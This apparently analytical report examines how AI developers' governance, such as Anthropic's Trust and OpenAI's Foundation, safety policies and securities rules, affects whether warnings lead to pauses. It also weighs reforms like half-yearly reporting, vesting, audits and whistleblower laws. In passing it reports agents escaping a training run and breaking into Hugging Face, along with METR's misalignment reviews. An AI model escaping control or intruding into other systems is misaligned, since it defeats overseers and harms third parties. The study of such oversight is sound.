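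Anthropic didn't join the August pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some releases and given some models to selected partners first. Limiting a release is easier than pausing because the company can keep selling. OpenAI offers its life sciences model, Rosalind, only to vetted customers, at three times the price of the previous model.

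### Which warnings led to action

| Case | Form of the warning | Who decided | What counted against acting | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' unease, then public complaints | OpenAI, no person named | Users' ratings and return rate | 3 days from full release to the start of the rollback |
| ChatGPT's flattery in general | Users' emails | OpenAI, no person named | Gains in maths, science and coding | About 5 months |
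| Meta's scam advertisements | Staff estimates and user reports | Executives, after meeting Zuckerberg | Revenue | About 2 years to a plan |
| Astra's cyber abilities | Test results | OpenAI, no person named | Delay to research | Date of first result not public |
| Escape of 20 September | Automatic alert | OpenAI, no person named | Delay to research | About 2.5 hours to stop the run |

Before the warnings that led to its 2026 pauses, OpenAI had decided what result would count as dangerous, or how long staff could take to dismiss an alert. Unlike in the case of the testers' unease, nobody had to persuade a product manager that a model "felt" wrong. But such rules cover only dangers somebody has thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI had tests for misuse that could block a launch, but none for flattery. The response to a new kind of fault therefore still depends on whether managers listen to the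 people who notice it first.

Another difference is that the earlier warnings competed with specific figures. The GPT-4o testers' warning competed with the rate at which users returned, and the Meta safety staff's with billions of dollars in revenue. In 2026, nobody had yet measured how much a pause would set a company back, so opponents of a pause had no comparable figure to cite. That may have made pausing easier, although executives who fear a rival can still imagine a very large loss.

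OpenAI may also have become more careful between 2025 and 2026, but the record doesn't show whether greater care or greater danger explains its response. A chatbot that flatters people and an agent that breaks into another company are very different problems, and the second involves lawyers and the police. Outsiders already knew about the Hugging Face attack when OpenAI announced its August pause. The Astra test results are better evidence of restraint because they came from inside the company, but OpenAI was already under scrutiny when they arrived.

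Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* and concluded that ethical oversight can lose its influence under competitive pressure even when it formally remains in place. The GPT-4o decision fits that description. But the study relies on company documents, public statements and reports of controversies, and all four companies faced strong competition, so it can't show that competition was the cause. The cases in this section may also be unrepresentative, since OpenAI announced its own pauses and Meta's decisions became public through leaks and a lawsuit.

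## Who can stop a launch, and how binding the safety rules are

OpenAI's accounts of its 2026 pauses don't identify who ordered them. Sam Altman presumably agreed, and a pause the chief executive wants needs no special powers. Stop authority is the power to halt or postpone a product, launch or training run even if the chief executive objects. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to explain to investors who controls the company before selling them shares.

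### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can balance the two in many ways, so who picks them matters a great deal.

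The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees with backgrounds such as AI safety and national security, and no financial interest in the company. The Trust votes through a special class of shares that earns no money. NPR reported that the founders effectively choose the other three directors because they jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of the Trust's seats needs additional approval. Without that approval, the Trust can fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

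The Trust doesn't normally vote on launches. If its directors heard about a problem in time, they could order the chief executive to postpone a launch and replace a chief executive who refused. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework in force since 8 July, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may train or release as a result. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards.

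The policy makes an exception for the marginal-risk argument, which holds that rivals' systems already create most of the risk. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is the only case in which the policy gives the trustees themselves a veto. Whether the argument plays a major role is a question of interpretation, and the policy leaves such questions to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concludes that the risk is low whatever rivals do, the two executives need no one else's approval.

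It is unclear whether the officer could stop a launch alone. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or release models, so a refusal should carry weight. Sharma asks how Anthropic would settle such a disagreement, and the policy has no procedure for it. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, in 2024. He is much harder to ignore than the risk officer at the invoice company, but he also has a far larger fortune that depends on the share price.

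Anthropic can also release a model between two Risk Reports, although it promises a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. Sharma describes a further check in the share filing. Before every release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. A board committee helps oversee safety and security, but the ordinary procedure doesn't require the directors to approve a launch.

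### What it takes to enforce the Trust's powers, or end them

If management refused to seat a director whom the Trust had elected, the trustees, the company or the holder of the founders' special share could go to court. Outside shareholders could enforce the trust agreement only if they held, alone or together, at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes continuously for a year before suing and until the case ended. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own.

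If the shares that count were worth $500 billion, a tenth of them would cost $50 billion. Someone who first bought shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026 couldn't sue until November 2027, long after any argument about delaying a model's release by two months would have ended.

There is a decent case for a high threshold, since a rival or a short seller could otherwise buy a few shares and sue the trustees. Sharma notes that shareholders also have other remedies. Under Delaware law, an investor with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and purpose, but the directors will usually win if they had no personal interest in the decision and informed themselves properly. Customers and the public can't bring such a suit.

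Founders and shareholders can also dissolve the Trust. According to NPR, this takes all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder can protect the Trust by refusing. But Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold a model back for a few months, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing the same way. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the same suspicion before Anthropic had published the Trust's terms.

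In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were due to sell shares soon at a high price, threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The dispute wasn't about a particular launch, and staff had reasons besides money to back Altman, but trustees who remember it may avoid confronting a popular chief executive even when they have the votes.

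### Stop authority at OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX

On paper, OpenAI now has the strongest authority to stop a launch. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed it, on conditions, to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own safety framework would permit it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have to balance their company's mission with shareholders' financial interests.

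The weakness is that nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company in 2025. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who weren't also directors of the company. The Foundation also owned about 26 per cent of the company, so a long delay would cost it money too. Still, the two states are outsiders with no shares to protect, and Anthropic has no equivalent outside overseer. According to NPR, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November 2026.

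| Developer | Who approves a risky launch | Who can overrule the chief executive | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The Trust (four) and the founders (three) |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The Safety and Security Committee, or the board | OpenAI Foundation |
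| Google | Executives and internal safety councils | Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half the votes |
| Meta | Executives under Mark Zuckerberg | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg, with about 61 per cent of the votes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Executives under Elon Musk | The board, whose members Musk can replace | Musk, with most of the votes |

Unlike Meta and SpaceX, Google is not run by a founder. Its founders, Page and Brin, could in principle back a safety team against the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but they could also press for faster development. In February 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Brin had urged staff on Google's Gemini models to work about 60 hours a week because of the race to AGI.

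xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. It is now part of a listed company that Musk controls, and no outside body has a role like that of Anthropic's Trust or the OpenAI Foundation.

### What founder control changes

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's five classes of shares, of which the company offered only one to the public, with the share structures at Meta and SpaceX. In all three companies, public shareholders can lose a vote against the founders even if they vote unanimously.

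Founder control can protect safety work. In the example of the $20 million repair, a founder who couldn't be fired and didn't plan to sell could ignore the fall in the share price and make the repair at once. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022 while Zuckerberg went on spending billions on virtual reality. Investors complained in public but couldn't stop him. But he cut 11,000 jobs that November, so even a founder with 61 per cent of the votes isn't indifferent to the share price. Anthropic's founders wouldn't be indifferent either, because each has a stake worth more than $20 billion and would lose about $600 million on paper if its value fell by 3 per cent.

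But a founder can use this protection for projects unrelated to safety, such as virtual reality. Voting control also does not address selfishness, which Roe blames more often than impatience. And if the founder misjudges a danger, nobody can overrule the decision. At an ordinary company, directors who believed an allegation like New Mexico's about chatbot companions for minors could dismiss the chief executive, but Zuckerberg can remove Meta's directors.

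Anthropic has tried to protect its founders from investor pressure while keeping a check on them, by giving the founders most of the general votes and the Trust the power to choose most of the board. This is a better design than Meta's if the trustees are willing to use their power. Mowshowitz doubts that they were chosen for that willingness, and thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

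### Rules that changed as they came close to binding

A board that can stop a launch still needs a rule for when to do so. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

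Anthropic had already loosened some details of its policy. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months, because the company thought rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it decided that its next security standard needn't cover sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It reasoned that the main danger came from the many users who could reach an unguarded model. Eight days after that decision, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the new standard.

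On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced its whole safety framework. The new one contains recommendations for the entire industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone, and a smaller set of plans that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this hadn't happened yet.

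In Version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

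Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors. The second promise is also less likely to apply when several rivals are close, because all of them must provide strong evidence of good safeguards. If four rivals each have an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, all four will do so only 41 per cent of the time. Unclear evidence also means the promise doesn't apply, whereas under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts, doubt leads to a pause.

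Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. This statement has some value, but any company may pause whenever it likes. In the racing model described earlier, a developer that could prove it would stay slower made its rivals slow a little too, but a promise that lapses when rivals speed up can't have that effect.

The July version also changed the definition of the threshold. If AI tools dramatically sped up research but something else slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed. It wants to identify the point at which AI progress begins to accelerate itself. According to Mowshowitz, automating AI research is also the core of the business plan in the share filing. If so, the promises to delay start to apply at about the time Anthropic has most to gain by continuing.

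One critic of the February rewrite objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions, and that Anthropic could change the new contents at any time. Readers debating *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether the company had ever explicitly promised to pause alone, though one thought it would be strange to read the older wording any other way. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in October. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility and listed costly steps it had taken for safety within the past year, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering requests about biology.

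The timing resembles that of Silicon Valley Bank's change to its model, but the bank had already broken its limit. Anthropic hadn't concluded that its models were over the research threshold, and it published each change with reasons. A company also studies a rule most closely just before the rule applies, so that is when it will find honest mistakes in it. One revision, in April 2026, strengthened oversight by giving the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But a rule that the company can rewrite whenever it is about to apply is closer to a statement of intentions than a binding rule. The board must approve changes, and the Trust is only consulted.

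In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety rules saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger anyway and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Its stricter reviews and pauses in 2026 suggest that it hasn't used the clause.

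The law makes some of the safety rules binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance document, and Calvin objects that this document has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei defends this too as a matter of flexibility.

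### Testing the marginal-risk argument

Other developers reason similarly. Google has written that whether it adopts its own safety protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reached the critical level only if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already posed might not count.

Suppose one unguarded model on the market creates a 10 per cent chance that somebody uses AI to cause a disaster this year. Two such models create a 12 per cent chance, since most attackers need only one. Two developers each allow themselves to add up to 3 percentage points of risk. Each correctly finds that, given the other's model, its own adds only 2 points, so each releases its model.

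The two assessments add up to 4 points, but the actual risk is 12, so neither developer counted the remaining 8. If each developer had assessed its model as if it were the only one, it would have found 10 points of risk and held it back, and the actual risk would have been zero. Each would also have held back if it had been sure the other would.

For a single developer the argument can be sound. If the rival's model is already out and cannot be recalled, holding back reduces the risk only from 12 to 10 per cent, and the world loses whatever good the second model would do. Anthropic's definition covers risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", so the argument depends on whether the rival's release can be avoided. It can be if the rival is waiting to see what Anthropic does.

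OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it seems, because safety standards could still fall across the industry. Suppose two developers block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a third launches a model that blocks 50 per cent. The first two could drop to 80 and 75 per cent and still be stricter than the third. The next careless developer would then start from a lower standard. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk mustn't meaningfully rise would prevent this if OpenAI applied it to the effect on rivals as well as to its own model.

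The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker who already has one model gains little from a second. But if two models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping and doing terrible damage, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. The second model adds 9 percentage points, three times the limit in the example. When the risk is loss of control, another company's reckless model therefore does almost nothing to excuse one's own, but Anthropic's definition doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of risk.

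Anthropic has attached some useful conditions to the argument. If it relies on the argument when industry-wide risk is high, it has to publish how it compares with competitors, how much the comparison mattered and what it did to encourage regulation. It also promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. These conditions, together with the approval of the board and the Trust, make the argument harder to use quietly. They don't stop other developers from using it, and those developers' models then become part of the risk that Anthropic can call unavoidable.

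### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

All of this relies on Anthropic being able to tell when the risk is high. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about was "very unlikely". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Two of the four arguments for the second claim supported only a conclusion of "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can together make a strong case, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

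METR, the evaluator that had investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, reviewed this reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with the conclusion, and their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

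This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic pays close attention to its reputation, so it deserves some credit for letting an outsider publish a harsh verdict on its methods. It also deserves some credit for the report's candour. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report discloses an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

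A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's staff saw a great deal of private data for this work, under an arrangement for embedded assessors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

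METR's agreement is therefore reassuring about July but less so about the next model, because an argument that a model is too weak to do much harm gets weaker with every improvement. METR's doubts also affect who decides, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead alone when they find the risk low. If Anthropic's methods missed a higher risk, its directors and trustees would never receive the report that needs their approval.

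### What people expected after the listing

In the weeks around Anthropic's listing, investors and critics mostly made forecasts, which no launch has tested. Phillips expected shareholders to watch for progress towards a business that no longer needs constant funding from investors and suppliers. Sharma thought investors should ask whether the power to pause would survive a missed revenue target, and advised boards to work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that sudden wealth among the staff would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

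Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI. Amodei, by contrast, said the money from the offering put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing.

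Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left. If that is right, new shareholders won't be able to vote out a chief executive who holds back a model. They can still sell their shares, which would immediately hurt the founders and employees. It would also hurt the company if its spending commitments force it to raise more money.

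## Measures that shorten the delay, and the evidence for them

Researchers have rarely measured whether a reform makes companies respond to warnings sooner. They have measured how some reforms affect investment, injuries, pollution and fraud, which is indirect evidence but much better than none. Only plausible arguments support the other reforms.

| Measure | Stage of the delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
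| Half-yearly instead of quarterly reports | Decision | Tested on investment, with conflicting results |
| Pay that executives can't cash in soon | Decision | Tested on investment and company news |
| Published safety records, inspections, independent audits | Detection and decision | Tested on injuries and pollution |
| Legal deadlines for reporting incidents | Action | Tested on data breaches |
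| Protection for whistleblowers | Escalation | Partly tested, mainly on fraud |
| Outside assessors inside AI companies | Detection and escalation | Plausible |
| Directors' duty of oversight | Escalation | Plausible |
| A pause funded in advance | Decision | Plausible |
| Insurance | Decision | Plausible, with mixed examples |

### Reporting twice a year

Reporting earnings less often gives a company fewer quarterly forecasts to miss. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report in place of their three quarterly ones. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) estimates that 5,976 companies would have the choice. American companies reported half-yearly between 1955 and 1970, though in much less detail than they do now.

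The best evidence for the change comes from American companies that began reporting more often between 1950 and 1970. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) compared them with companies whose schedule stayed the same, and found that the companies reporting more often cut their annual investment by roughly 1.5 to 2 per cent of total assets. For a company with $10 billion of assets, that is $150 million to $200 million a year.

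Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found no similar effect in Britain, which required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014. Investment didn't change noticeably when the requirement began. By the end of 2015, fewer than a tenth of the companies had stopped reporting quarterly. Those that stopped invested no differently from those that continued, but fewer analysts covered them afterwards.

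The two results can be reconciled. A British quarterly statement could be a few paragraphs of description with no profit figure, so it gave managers less of a target to hit. The American study is probably the better guide to the effects of frequent profit figures, although it describes a stock market of sixty years ago. The British study is a better guide to what happens when a government makes quarterly reports optional, and it found that very little changed.

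American companies might behave differently. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports a survey of 2,500 analysts and portfolio managers, only 32 per cent of whom expected companies to keep filing quarterly if they had the choice. But the law firm Fenwick (2026) points out that a company that switches to half-yearly filing could still announce its first- and third-quarter earnings. Analysts would then keep forecasting those earnings, and the earnings pressure would remain.

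If companies reported half-yearly instead of quarterly, managers would have fewer targets to protect but longer waits between them. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that a company making bad decisions every three months would just make bigger ones every six. The example of the $20 million repair suggests that this is partly right. A manager who finds a fault in January has to postpone the repair until April to keep its cost out of a quarterly result, but until July to keep it out of a half-yearly one. If a three-month delay adds $50 million of harm, a six-month delay adds about $100 million. The manager would then delay only if the weight on today's share price were above 10 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent under quarterly reporting. Fewer managers would therefore postpone the repair, but those who did would leave the fault in place for twice as long.

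Less frequent reports could also slow the detection of problems. The SEC warns that investors would have fewer chances to notice poor decisions before they compound, that outside accountants might find errors later, and that fewer analysts might follow a company. Losing analysts could affect safety, since Bradley and colleagues found more injuries at workplaces whose companies had lost one. But the SEC also says that less scrutiny could reduce the temptation to focus on short-term results, and that executive pay and earnings guidance may contribute more to short-termism than the reporting schedule does.

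The saving on paperwork would also leave little money for safety. The SEC estimates it at $198,000 a year for each company, according to XBRL US (2026), which is about 0.04 cents a share for a company with 500 million shares.

Most public letters about the SEC's semi-annual reporting proposal oppose it. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, tracked the letters in *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker (S7-2026-15)* (Zach, 2026). He used a language model to classify each letter under three different sets of instructions and took the majority result. Almazora reports that about 97 per cent of the 11,997 letters classified by 9 July opposed the change, and that nearly 60,000 people had sent form letters against it. When the SEC last asked for comments, in 2018, only 43 per cent of respondents were opposed. According to Mondaq, that attempt never led to a formal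 proposal.

By August the total had passed 200,000, according to *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) by Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the change. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, replied that companies could keep reporting quarterly, but many critics object to giving them the choice. About 70 per cent of the professionals in the survey opposed any flexibility. A group of securities-law scholars that calls itself the Shadow SEC took a milder position. It wanted to keep the quarterly requirement but regarded a choice as second best, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 8* (2026).

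These letters show what investors want but not whether managers would become more patient, though some address that question. The 24 investors, unions and campaign groups behind a letter from AFREF (2026) argue that the rule wouldn't encourage long-term strategy. A group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal as a whole overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

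The change was still a proposal when that article appeared on 24 November. If the SEC adopts it before the end of the year, companies whose financial year ends in December could first switch when they file their annual reports in early 2027, according to Debevoise's *Breaking the Quarterly Cycle* (2026). Anthropic would therefore choose its reporting schedule within months of listing.

### Changing when executives can sell

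In Stein's model, managers have no reason to inflate results if they won't sell shares afterward. Boards can reduce such sales by making executives wait longer for their shares to vest, which is when they own the shares outright and can usually sell them.

Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) studied quarters in which many of a chief executive's shares vest. Boards normally set vesting dates years beforehand, so the dates can't be a response to that quarter's business. The more stock was due to vest, the less the company's spending on research and equipment grew in that quarter. Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang later found that vesting also made share buybacks and takeovers more likely, and that the company's shares tended to do badly over the following years.

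Vesting dates also affect how much news companies release. Edmans and three co-authors (2018) found that companies made about 20 per cent more optional announcements in months when the chief executive's shares were due to vest, and that the extra news was good. Nobody has run the same comparison on safety spending or recalls, but an executive who saves up good news for a vesting month would presumably prefer not to announce a dangerous fault that month.

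How evenly shares vest may matter as much as how long they take to vest. Suppose an executive's shares vest over five years, and the board keeps the holding level with new grants. If a fifth of the shares vest together each year, the executive sells about 20 per cent in one quarter, well above the 5.3 per cent threshold at which a manager delays the $20 million repair. If they vest in twenty quarterly parts, the executive sells 5 per cent each quarter, just below the threshold, and makes the repair. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the threshold falls to 0.55 per cent and the executive delays under either schedule.

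Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) studied roughly 800 shareholder proposals on long-term pay that were voted on between 1997 and 2012. They compared companies where a proposal narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed. Whether a proposal gets 50.5 or 49.5 per cent is mostly luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, which makes the comparison close to an experiment. Companies where the proposal passed rose in value and later spent more on innovation and on relations with employees and other non-shareholders. The method can't show the effect at companies where the vote wasn't close, and most votes on such proposals are only advisory.

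Shareholders may soon find it harder to force votes like these. In September the SEC moved to rescind Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders who meet certain conditions put a proposal on the company's own ballot (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). The agency was also preparing to reduce what companies must disclose about executives' pay, according to Law360's *SEC Moves Closer To Curtailing Executive Pay Disclosures*. Both changes would make it harder for outsiders to see whether an AI developer's bonuses reward speed.

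Clawbacks let a company recover pay it has already handed over. Since late 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover excess bonuses if they correct their accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong. This rule doesn't cover executives who put off a repair and collect their bonuses before the harm appears, because delaying a repair doesn't falsify the accounts. The rule could even encourage such delays. Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen and colleagues (2015) found that companies that had adopted clawbacks voluntarily did less creative accounting afterwards but cut real spending more.

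A board can write a broader policy for cancelling or recovering executives' pay. Wells Fargo's directors cancelled or recovered more than $130 million of John Stumpf's and Carrie Tolstedt's pay, but only after the scandal, and the threat of losing pay works only if executives expect it beforehand. If bonuses depend on safety results, managers can earn them by not recording incidents.

### Inspections, audits and published safety records

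The strongest evidence that outside scrutiny improves safety comes from randomly assigned inspections. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked by lottery with 409 similar ones they hadn't. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries, and their injury costs were 26 per cent lower. Because of the lottery, differences in management can't explain the gap, as they might in most of the research on earnings pressure.

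Publicity can improve safety even when the information is already public. Since 2010, listed American mine owners have had to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although the regulator had already posted the same figures online. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that violations then fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, compared with mines whose owners didn't report to the SEC. The improvement in safety came with a fall of about 0.9 per cent in output per worker. Mine owners publish these figures in their quarterly and annual reports, so investors would see them less often if the companies switched to half-yearly reports.

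Private auditors are less reliable when the company they check hires them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors had been reporting pollution just below the legal limit whatever the true level. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid the fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of the readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report pollution as within the limit when it was above it, and the factories then polluted less.

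An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. An auditor that depends on a developer for next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as the old auditors in Gujarat. AI auditors also have a harder job, because an inspector can measure sulphur dioxide in a chimney but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is misaligned. The injury and pollution results therefore support audits in general more than they support the Illinois requirement.

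### Deadlines and whistleblowers

California requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Officials who learn of an incident that quickly can warn other developers or demand a response, even if the company would rather investigate for months.

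Laws that make companies tell customers about stolen data are the nearest tested equivalent. American states adopted them at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) could compare states with and without them. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6 per cent, which is a modest benefit, but they are also inexpensive.

A reporting deadline can't speed up anything that happens before it starts to run. GM had five working days to report a defect, but its staff spent 20 months studying the ignition switch before deciding it was defective. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer that takes a long time to decide is still within the law. Most warnings aren't incidents. When the invoice company's engineer saw 3 odd results in 2,000 trial runs, nobody had been hurt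 and no model had escaped, so neither state's law would have required a report.

Employees can shorten the delay by raising the alarm. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17 per cent of them, more than the SEC or the auditors. The figure was 41 per cent in health care, where whistleblowers can collect part of the money the government recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries. Rewards seem to matter, and so does the risk to the employee. About four-fifths of the employees who gave their names lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

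Reports made inside the company may be even more useful, because they can arrive before any crime occurs. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) examined records from internal reporting systems and found that companies receiving more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Better-run companies may also encourage more reports, so the reporting systems may not have caused the difference.

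California's SB 53 uses both channels. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for handling the most serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues with power to act. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report internally, send whoever files a report monthly updates, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning sent this way bypasses the chain of managers, where many warnings stop. But a quarter is a long wait, roughly as long as the invoice company's warning took to reach its board by the ordinary route.

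The protection has gaps that matter at AI developers. It covers staff who assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer in another department who discovers a fault may have to rely on weaker general laws. Its list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR, which is at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers. The law also offers no reward, although an AI researcher with valuable shares would have much more to lose than most people in the fraud study.

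### Assessors inside the AI companies

A new arrangement lets outsiders see warnings directly. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

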